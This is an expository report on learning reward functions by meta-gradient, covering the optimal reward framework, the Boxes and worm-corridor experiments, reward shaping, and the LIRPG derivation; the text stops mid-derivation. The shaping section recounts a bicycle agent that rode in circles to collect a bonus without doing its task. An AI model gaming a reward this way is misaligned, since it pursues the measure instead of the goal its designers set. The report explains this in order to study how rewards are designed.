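# Learning reward functions by meta-gradient: can a reward carry knowledge from one training lifetime to the next?

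## What does a reward do while an agent is learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that follows each action, and normally a person writes the function that produces it. In a small line of research, a computer learns that function instead. Researchers train an agent on a candidate reward function, measure how well the agent does at the task they care about, and adjust the function so that the next agent does better. The adjustment uses a meta-gradient, a derivative computed back through the agent's learning steps to the reward function. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained reward functions this way over entire training runs, each with a new agent that started from random behaviour. Only the reward function passed from one agent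 to the next, so anything that later agents gained from earlier ones had to be in it.

### A grid world with a hidden goal

One of their test environments, Empty Rooms, is small enough to introduce the basic vocabulary. It is a grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in the middle of the top-left room and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Only one cell, the goal, gives a reward (say 1). The agent cannot see where the goal is.

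The agent's state is its current situation, here its position on the grid, and each move is an action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task. In Empty Rooms, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps, and the next one begins from the same starting cell.

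The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so taking longer slightly reduces the reward's value. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process ends at the next step, in which case 0.99 suits an agent that expects to last about 100 steps. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Many agents learn an estimate of these values, called a value function,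 alongside the policy.

### How the reward reaches the policy

Nobody shows the agent the right move. It has only its own actions and the rewards that came after them, and it needs some way of turning these into a better policy. The methods in this report's central study use the policy gradient. After each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the simplest version changes the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

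The gradient term gives the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action just taken more probable. The return $G_t$ and the small step size $\alpha$ set how far to move. In the slightly loose summary of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this family, raises the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowers it for actions that lead to low ones. The formula itself raises the probability of any action followed by a positive return, and an action with a small return becomes less probable only because others gain more. Most implementations therefore subtract the value function's estimate from the return, so that an action becomes more probable only if the return was higher than expected.

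Suppose the agent stands in a doorway and is equally likely to go left or right, with one adjustable preference for each. It goes right, and the return that follows is 0.86. With a step size of 0.1, a single update raises the probability of going right from 50% to about 52.1%. If the agent had instead wandered until the time limit, the return would have been 0, so the update would have been 0 and the probability would have stayed at 50%. Under the plain formula, an agent can spend many episodes in the wrong rooms and learn nothing from any of them. Successful updates don't reliably lead to the best policy either, because the gradient is only a local direction in parameter space, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions.

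The reward enters this procedure only through $G_t$, which appears only in the update. The policy chooses each action from the state, without using the reward. If $\alpha$ is zero, every reward function yields the same behaviour. The reward therefore acts slowly. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in a reward affects behaviour only through learning, whereas knowledge in a policy can affect it at once. The reward can still have a large effect, since enough updates on a different reward can turn the same initial policy into a quite different one.

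### Exploring, exploiting and forgetting

Because the agent learns only from what it tries, it has to decide how much to try. The standard illustration, which Murphy also uses, is a gambler in front of a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Pulling different arms to find the best machine is exploration, and staying with the best machine found so far is exploitation. The gambler can't do both with the same pull. In Empty Rooms, a sensible agent would search unvisited cells until it finds the goal, then walk straight back to it in every later episode.

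A person who hadn't found the goal in one episode would naturally search different rooms in the next. An ordinary agent has trouble doing this because it keeps so little between episodes. Murphy notes that when a new episode resets the environment, the agent typically resets its internal state as well, while its policy parameters $\theta$ change more slowly. So the agent starts episode two in the same cell as before, with the same probability of moving in each direction unless $\theta$ has changed. It keeps no list of the rooms it has searched, so episode one can affect its behavior only through a change in $\theta$, and if it never found the goal, there may be no such change.

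### Episodes and lifetimes

This is the reason for a unit longer than the episode. A lifetime is the whole training run of one agent, from random initialisation to the end of training. In Empty Rooms Zheng and colleagues set it at 200 episodes, which is at most 20,000 steps; their other environments run from 50 to 5,000 episodes. The goal stays in one cell for the whole of a lifetime and moves to a new one, at random, for the next. The lifetime return adds up reward over all of it:

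$$G^{\text{ep}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T_{\text{ep}}-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \qquad\qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

Here $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the number of steps in the episode and $T$ is the number in the lifetime. Both sums use the designer's rewards, which may differ from the rewards the agent learns from. Although the two formulas look almost the same, a behaviour that scores well under one can score badly under the other.

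Suppose a room contains a token, a red box and a blue box, and each episode ends when the agent takes one of them. The token is always worth 0.2. One box is worth +1 and the other −1, and chance decides which is which at the start of each lifetime of ten episodes. Without discounting, the sums are:

| Behaviour | Episode 1 | Episodes 2–10 | Lifetime return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the token every time | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
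| Open red, find +1, keep opening red | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Open red, find −1, open blue from then on | −1 | 9 | 8 |

In the first episode, opening a box earns 0 on average, less than the 0.2 from the token. Over the lifetime, though, even an unlucky agent that starts with −1 earns four times as much as the cautious agent that takes the token. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an objective that scores each episode separately penalises a bad exploratory episode, whereas a lifetime objective can credit that episode with the later gains it made possible.

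The lifetime return counts rewards from the first step, including those received while exploring, which is not always what a designer needs. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) writes the objective with a number $K$ of opening episodes that do not count. The lifetime return is the strictest case, $K = 0$, which suits a robot that goes straight to work. $K$ can be larger for a robot that can practise in a laboratory before anyone depends on it. The choice of $K$ affects which exploration is worthwhile. With $K = 1$ in the room above, opening the wrong box in the first episode would not lower the objective, whether the box was worth −1 or −100.

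An ordinary policy-gradient agent would not behave like the last row of the table. Suppose it starts with a probability of one third for each option and a step size of 0.1, then opens the red box and receives −1. One update lowers the probability of red from 33.3% to 31.1% and raises the blue box and the token to 34.4% each. Anyone who knew how the room worked would now open blue. The update uses only the return and no knowledge of the room, so it raises the best option, blue, by the same amount as the mediocre one, the token.

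Beck and colleagues describe the general problem. In a single fixed task, a policy that depends only on the current state is enough. When the agent does not know which task it faces, the task is a hidden part of the state, and the best behaviour depends on the history so far or on a summary of it, such as a probability for each possible task. In the room with the boxes, it is useful to know that if the red box is bad, the blue one is good. This is true in every lifetime, so earlier agents could have gathered the evidence for it, if there was somewhere to store it.

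### Learning in two loops

Meta-learning is a way of gathering such evidence. It puts a second learning process around the first, and in outline it runs like this:

1. Draw a task from the task distribution (the set of possible tasks, with their probabilities) and start a fresh agent on it.
2. Let the agent work through its episodes and update its policy as it goes. This is the inner loop.
3. Score the results, and use the score to adjust whichever component will carry over to the next agent. This is the outer loop.
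4. Discard the agent, keep the component, and go back to the first step.

Many implementations take outer steps during a lifetime instead of waiting for its end, but the inner and outer loops have the same roles. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook. Kitchens differ in layout, and learning each one from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. Meta-learning would train the robot across many kitchens so that it adapts quickly to a new one. They also note that the outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training, because each lifetime is in effect one example, and that a learning procedure fitted to one set of tasks may do worse on others.

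Methods differ in what they carry over. MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) carries over the policy's starting parameters, which the outer loop chooses so that one or two policy-gradient steps on a new task already give good behaviour. RL² (Fast RL via Slow RL) carries over a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory. The network takes the latest reward as an input, and its memory persists across episodes until the lifetime ends. Such an agent could open red, receive −1 and turn to blue in the next episode without any change to its weights, so it is an exception to the rule that reward acts only through updates.

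### Where knowledge can be kept

Zheng and colleagues speak of "loci of knowledge", meaning the parts of an agent in which a designer or a learning process can deposit something for later use. With the reward and the update rule included, the main ones are:

- the policy, which might start out with a habit of heading for doorways, or contain a complete search routine;
- the value function, which can hold estimates of how promising each part of the grid is;
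- the model of the environment, for agents that have one, which predicts where each move leads and where the walls are;
- the state representation, the features through which the agent registers its surroundings;
- the update rule, the procedure that turns experience into parameter changes, down to details such as the step size;
- the reward function.

The reward is the most unusual place on this list to store knowledge. Most work treats it as given, and the usual advice is to keep know-how out of it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The reward also affects behavior only through learning, so even with an ideal reward function, a new agent starts by acting at random and has to learn to do better. But a reward function need not refer to any particular agent's parameters, so in principle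 an agent with different controls or a different learning algorithm could learn from the same one. Zheng and colleagues expect the best place for knowledge to depend on what kind of knowledge a task calls for, and they do not claim that the reward is better than the others.

They ask whether a reward can carry knowledge from earlier lifetimes. In the room with the boxes, the reward function would have to be shaped by many earlier lifetimes, depend on the history of the present one, and favour the blue box as soon as the red one has turned out badly. It would also have to favour the blue box strongly enough for a newly initialised agent, learning by small updates, to change its behaviour while there are still episodes left to gain from.

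## How does what a designer wants differ from what an agent should be rewarded for?

A reward normally both measures how well the agent has done and drives the updates by which the agent learns. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, point out that researchers seldom ask whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. Using one reward for both purposes keeps the design simple, but storing knowledge in a reward requires two, because the reward that trains the agent will then differ from the one used to score it.

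### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the problem through evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, or fitness, but an animal doesn't learn from a running count of its descendants. It learns from food, sex, pain and play, which bear on fitness by shorter or longer routes. The three authors asked what reward function a designer would choose in evolution's place, and their framework has four parts:

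- an agent $A$, complete with its learning algorithm and settings but without a reward function;
- a set $R_A$ of reward functions that this agent could use;
- a distribution $P$ of environments in which it should do well;
- a fitness function $F$, which gives a single score to the history $h$ of a whole lifetime.

The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

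The notation $\langle A(r), E \rangle$ stands for agent $A$ learning from reward $r$ in environment $E$. To evaluate a candidate reward $r$, one runs the agent for a lifetime, scores its history with $F$, and averages the scores over many lifetimes and environments.

One candidate rewards each gain in fitness as it occurs. If fitness counts children, this fitness-based reward is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. The framework requires $R_A$ to contain it, so the best candidate can't score lower than the fitness-based reward. This holds by definition for every agent and set of environments, but the guarantee is weak. The optimal reward may do worse in some individual environments or only tie on average, and a real search may not find it. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), a longer paper from the following year, concedes the last point and claims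 only that some rewards give an advantage over others.

### The Boxes experiment

Both papers tested the idea in a 6×6 grid of four 3×3 rooms, separated by barriers with gaps to pass through. At the start of each lifetime, the researchers put two boxes in randomly chosen corners, where they stay until the lifetime ends. This gives six possible environments. The agent can move in four directions, open a box and eat. An opened box is half-open for one step and then fully open. Food escapes from a fully open box, so the agent has to eat during the half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and a closed box contains food again. Each meal adds one to fitness and makes the agent "satiated" for one step. Otherwise the agent is "hungry".

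The agent uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated return $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. After each step it moves one entry towards the reward it has just received plus the best estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b)\big]$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves. Each candidate reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status, regardless of where the agent is. The researchers tried 54,000 candidates and averaged each one's fitness over 200 sampled environments.

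They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition a lifetime lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition it lasts 20,000 steps and there is no food at all in the first half, so nothing the agent does before step 10,000 can raise its fitness. The winning rewards were these:

| State | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
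|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

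The fitness-based rewards distinguish only between satiated and hungry. In the constant condition, the best reward function also assigns 0.1 or 0.2 to a half-open box, whether or not the agent goes on to eat. In the step condition, it assigns −0.01 to a half-open box and −0.05 to every other hungry state. Singh and colleagues write of positive reward for activities that have no direct link to fitness, but in the step condition the reward for opening a box is positive only relative to the other hungry states.

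That small difference lets the agent learn something during the foodless half. The fitness-based reward is −0.01 at every step whatever the agent does, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ every policy has a value of −1 and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Under the best reward, a policy that never opens a box has a value of −5, while one that opens a box every ten steps has a value of about −4.6. The agent therefore learns where the boxes are and how to open them, and it can start eating at full speed when food appears. With the fitness-based reward, it can't start learning this until step 10,000.

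In both conditions, the best reward produced more fitness than the best fitness-based one. Agents that learned from it ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. The reward values in the table, 0.7 for eating with both boxes open and 0.3 for eating with only one open, also encourage eating from both.

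Some candidate rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time than the best reward did, but those agents didn't stop to eat. A companion experiment in the 2009 paper had the same trade-off. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and water added nothing to fitness. Of 3,240 candidate rewards, the only ones that beat the best fitness-based reward had an extra penalty for being thirsty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. Some of the other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

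Even the fitness-based rewards needed tuning. The simplest version, which gave 0 in every hungry state, did much worse than the version that gave −0.005. The agent's table of estimates starts near zero, so a slightly negative reward for hungry steps soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than the untried ones, which it then tries. Lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change which behaviour is best in an endless task like this one, but it changed how quickly the agent found that behaviour.

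The researchers made this discovery possible by choosing a closing probability that made running between the boxes worthwhile, and by letting the reward depend on box status so that playing with boxes could be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that useful rewards of this sort exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are. Trying every candidate is impractical for a reward with thousands of parameters, and Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) soon turned to gradients instead in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*.

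### A reward for doing something different

The second experiment in the 2010 paper uses a smaller world, a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it is standing on it. It plans with a model it learns from experience. The model treats what the agent sees now as the whole state of the world, so it has no record of which corridors the agent has just found empty.

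The candidate rewards here combine a payment for eating with a payment for novelty. The novelty term is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. It is 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, the average number of worms was:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
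|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The agent with the fitness-based reward did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so the agent got stuck. The best reward left the model uncorrected but discouraged repeating the same moves, so the agent searched the corridors one after another for its whole life.

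### Why limits matter

Both winning rewards made up for something the agent lacked. In Boxes it had too little time to learn, and in the corridors it had no memory of where it had looked. Sorg and colleagues generalized from this, conjecturing that an unbounded agent, one whose designer can choose freely among all possible ways of responding to a history, gains nothing from a separate reward.

 The reasoning is short: if the best possible behaviour is already among the designer's options, no reward can improve on it.

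Sorg and colleagues tested the claim in the same corridors, this time with the worm in plain view. They limited how many steps ahead the agent could plan, from 0 to 9, and searched for the best reward at each depth. The longest route to a worm requires looking 8 steps ahead. At depth 8 or more, the designer's own reward led to the best possible performance. At depth 0, the agent didn't plan, so every reward led to the same random moves. At depths in between, a reward for novelty helped a lot, because it made an agent that couldn't plan as far as the worm search systematically. At some depths, the better reward helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

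Three of their other results show how far such a remedy goes:

- With the worm hidden again, the best reward earned 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that kept track of where it had looked earned 0.1153, so the reward made up about 65% of what the missing memory cost.
- In a grid with a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two cells apart, a penalty for places that its model predicted badly raised the rate from 0.0138 to 0.0895. The best agent that avoided the room reached 0.0903.
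- On Acrobot, a standard task in which the agent swings a two-part arm above a line, payment for the height of the tip beat the designer's reward, a penalty per time step, at all but the coarsest resolution of the agent's value estimates.

An agent can be limited by ignorance as well as by a shortage of computing power. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood its world would do best by caring only about how many descendants it has. An agent without that understanding does better by valuing things like eating for their own sake. A newly initialised agent understands nothing of its world, so by this standard every agent in the lifetime experiments is severely limited.

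The optimal reward $r^*_A$ also depends on the agent $A$. A novelty bonus that helps a forgetful agent could distract one with a good memory. This is a reason to doubt that a single reward function will serve many kinds of agent.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when a person or animal does it for its own sake. The term goes back to Harlow's 1950 report of monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. In later experiments, hungry rats sometimes explored a new space before eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

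In much of machine learning, an intrinsic reward is a bonus for novelty or curiosity. A designer might reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, or for events it failed to predict. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that this differs from rewarding correct predictions. Under his proposal, an agent that already predicts its surroundings perfectly gets no further reward from them.

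In the literature on learned rewards, "intrinsic" has a broader meaning. Zheng and colleagues call a reward intrinsic if it helps the agent learn, whatever behavior it encourages. Such a reward might encourage novelty in one set of tasks and penalize it in another.

An animal's brain produces all of its reward signals, and most of them depend on conditions both inside and outside the animal. The reward from food, for example, depends on the food and on how hungry the animal is. Barto and colleagues therefore reject the view that intrinsic rewards come from inside the agent and extrinsic ones from outside.

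The distinction also differs from the older one between primary and secondary reward. A primary reward works from birth, while a secondary reward becomes rewarding because the animal learns that it predicts a primary one, as a sound might come to predict food. The evidence went against the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, which implied that curiosity is secondary and that animals acquire it because exploring has led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such connection, and exploring stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas a secondary reward would fade.

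In a reinforcement learning agent, the reward function is primary and the value function is secondary. An agent in Boxes starts life with a reward for opening boxes, then learns to value the corridor that leads to one. A learned intrinsic reward is still primary for the agent that receives it, because the learning took place in earlier lifetimes.

### A continuum or a sharp split?

Singh and colleagues conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ only in degree, with no clear boundary between them. Eating increases fitness directly and opening boxes does so indirectly, but the same search produced rewards for both because both increase fitness. Similarly, sex is more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it.

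Zheng and colleagues distinguish sharply between extrinsic reward, which defines the task and expresses the designer's preferences, and intrinsic reward, which helps the agent learn. They credit this distinction to the 2010 paper, although that paper argues against a hard boundary.

The two accounts draw the line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward in different places. In Boxes, a meal adds one point of fitness and gives the agent a reward of up to 0.7, while opening a box gives up to 0.2. Singh and colleagues treat the fitness point as a score outside the agent, the 0.7 as extrinsic reward and the 0.2 as intrinsic. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the fitness point is the extrinsic reward, and the 0.7 and the 0.2 are both intrinsic. They distinguish the number used to evaluate the agent from the number used to train it, and the continuum falls entirely within the training reward. Singh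 and colleagues come close to this view when they remark that, strictly speaking, all primary reward could count as intrinsic.

Reward functions therefore fall on a continuum in what they reward, but there is a sharp split between using one to measure what the designer wants and using one to train the agent. One function can fill both roles, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and nobody could tell its role from the function alone. Meta-gradient methods depend on this split because the outer loop needs a fixed measure against which to adjust the agent's reward.

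### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers added extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, long before anyone tried to learn reward functions. But an agent can learn to collect the extra rewards without doing the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that got a bonus for riding a bicycle towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

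Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

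If the potential is zero where episodes end, the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, a cyclist who rides in a circle earns no added reward for the loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change preserves the best policy in every environment.

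The guarantee limits what such a bonus can do. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one without it that starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Singh and colleagues argue that the agent eventually unlearns these starting values. That would be a problem in the step condition, where an interest in boxes has to survive 10,000 steps without food, and for the agent in the corridors, which needed a permanent change in its behaviour. Singh and colleagues add that preserving the best policy is of little use to an agent that can't reach it.

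An intrinsic reward may make such a change, but without the guarantee. Some rewards in Boxes produced agents that opened boxes but neglected to eat, much like the cyclist. The search rejected these rewards because it scored each agent on meals eaten, so the protection depends on how good that score is. Singh and colleagues accept the usual advice against putting knowledge of how to do a task into a reward, except when an extensive search found the reward.

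### What plays the part of reward in an animal?

The optimal reward framework borrowed its central idea from evolution, and psychologists and philosophers have since asked what reward corresponds to in real animals. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, describe a "reward paradox". Nothing in nature gives out rewards the way a video game gives out points. An animal that eats an apple gets only a taste, and has to work out what that taste is worth. They doubt that built-in rewards from evolution fully explain this, because a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. They propose that people have target levels for things like hunger, money and moral worth, that they form new targets as they learn, and that reward is progress towards these targets. The optimal reward framework can accommodate some of this, since it lets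 a reward depend on the agent's whole history, though the rewards in Boxes and the corridors were far simpler.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that people ask too much of reward when they expect it to be both a simple inborn signal that updates the mind and the thing a person ultimately wants. If the signal is what we want, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the fulfilment of mature goals, such as proving a theorem, it is hard to explain how anyone learned those goals. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the signal is evidence about a separate quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Pressing the button would then produce misleading evidence, as an optical illusion does.

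This resembles the split between the designer's measure and the training signal, except that both are now inside one mind. The standard for a good signal also differs. In de Font-Reaulx's account, ordinary value learning still works if the signal is right on average about the basic value of each step, and it fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is taken as a sign of healthy food. As evidence about fitness, the reward for opening a box fails that test because it gives 0.2 for a step that adds no meal, yet agents that learn from it eat more. Both accounts can be right, because de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the agent's own thinking and doesn't equate it with fitness, which the agents in Boxes don't represent at all.

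## How can a reward function be trained by gradient?

The exhaustive search in Boxes tried 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments each, or 10.8 million lifetimes per condition, to set a handful of parameters. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of reward functions to try. A gradient avoids this because a single run gives an estimate of whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the designer's return, for all parameters at once. Computing the gradient requires a formula for how the reward parameters affect what the agent does, and that formula depends on how the agent turns reward into behaviour.

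### Agents that plan

Sorg and colleagues worked out the formula for agents that plan. Before every move, such an agent uses a model of its world to look $d$ steps ahead. It scores each action by the reward it expects to collect and gives actions with higher scores a higher probability. The scores depend on the reward parameters $\eta$ and the action probabilities $\mu$ depend on the scores, so the gradient of the designer's average reward $U$ splits into two factors:

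$$\nabla_\eta U = \nabla_\mu U \cdot \nabla_\eta \mu$$

The factor $\nabla_\mu U$ comes from the ordinary policy gradient. The factor $\nabla_\eta \mu$ requires differentiating through the planning, and this calculation is much like planning itself. The derivative of an action's score is the derivative of its immediate reward plus the discounted derivative of the scores one step later, so the agent can compute scores and derivatives in the same pass.

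Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design) in the corridors with a visible worm, and started each agent with the designer's own reward. As in their earlier experiment, only agents that couldn't plan as far as the worm gained from a new reward. When the reward function had a separate entry for every combination of situation and action, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible rate within 5,000 steps. They then gave the agents a false model of the world that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but agents at all depths eventually reached the best rate. They also proved that a flexible enough reward function can be set to make up for any error in the model.

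Changing a planning agent's reward function changes its next plan, so its behaviour responds immediately. With a planning depth of zero, the agent prefers the actions with the highest immediate reward, so its reward function is effectively a policy. A learning agent responds to a new reward only after updating its policy, so the gradient must also pass through that update.

### Agents that learn

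Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, took the gradient through the updates of SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that also keeps a table of estimated returns. They ran an agent for a whole lifetime, then worked backwards from its last step to its first. At each step they computed how a change in the reward would have altered the table, and thereby the policy and the agent's fitness. After 30 lifetimes of training in Boxes, their reward function produced a total fitness of 13,833 in tests, compared with 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple hand-made one.

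Training the reward by gradient takes far less computation than exhaustive search, but its small lead in performance is less impressive than it looks. Singh and colleagues chose their reward for a Q-learning agent, and the best reward depends on the agent. The gradient-trained reward also did very well for some positions of the boxes and badly for others. Dabney and Barto found that their gradients tended to vanish or explode, and a lifetime in which the agent never ate gave no gradient.

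Eight years later, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) applied the same idea to large neural networks. It left the rewards unchanged and trained how the agent adds them up, mainly by adjusting the discount factor, which most researchers set by hand. The agent updates its policy on one stretch of experience with the current discount, and the algorithm then scores the new policy on another stretch with a fixed reference discount. The chain rule gives the direction in which changing the current discount would have led to a policy with a higher score. The fixed reference discount serves as the designer's measure. If the discount being trained also defined the score, the algorithm could raise the score by changing the measure instead of improving the policy.

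Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, a standard benchmark at the time. They scored each agent on a scale where 100% matches a human player and took the median over the games. With episodes that began at random points from human play, the results were:

| Discount in the agent's updates | Fixed or reference value 0.99 | Fixed or reference value 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
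| Fixed by hand | 144.4% | 211.9% |
| Learned by meta-gradient | 233.2% | 267.9% |

The learned discount scored higher than the fixed one in both columns. But raising the fixed discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 added 67.5 points, more than the 56.0 that the meta-gradient added in the second column, where that change had already been made. Learning the discount also makes the value function's estimates go out of date whenever the discount changes. Xu and colleagues solved this by giving the networks the current discount as an input. Without that input, the median in the second column fell to 183%, below the result for a fixed discount.

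A discount factor is a single number, but a reward function can assign a different number to every situation. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) later also trained something more complex than a discount factor, a network that computes the agent's training target.

### LIRPG, line by line

At about the same time as Xu and colleagues, Zheng, Oh and Singh trained the reward function itself in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). They described learning a reward for a learning agent as an open problem, which overlooks Dabney and Barto's work with small tables. They may well be right in their narrower claim to have the first such algorithm for policy-gradient agents with complex inputs such as images.

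The algorithm is called LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient). Its agent contains a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a reward network with parameters $\eta$. The reward network takes a state and an action and outputs an intrinsic reward $r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s,a)$ between −1 and 1. Both $\theta$ and $\eta$ start at random values. The agent plays an episode and then makes two updates, one to the policy and one to the reward network.

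**The policy step.** The agent learns from the extrinsic reward plus $\lambda$ times the intrinsic reward, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. This is the ordinary policy gradient with a different return:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \, G^{\text{ex+in}}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G^{\text{ex+in}}_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\big[r^{\text{ex}}_i + \lambda\, r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\big]$$

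**The reward step.** Let $J^{\text{ex}}$ be the extrinsic return that the updated policy can expect in an episode. The intrinsic reward doesn't count towards $J^{\text{ex}}$ and can affect it only by having changed $\theta'$. The chain rule therefore gives the meta-gradient as a product:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}}$ is the direction in which the updated policy should move to earn more extrinsic reward. It is another policy gradient, this time with the extrinsic return alone:

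$$\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \approx G^{\text{ex}}_t \, \nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor $\nabla_\eta \theta'$ measures how the updated policy would have differed if the reward function had been slightly different. To find it, one differentiates the policy step with respect to $\eta$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\eta \theta' &= \nabla_\eta \big[\theta + \alpha\, G^{\text{ex+in}}_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] \\
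&= \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)
\end{aligned}$$

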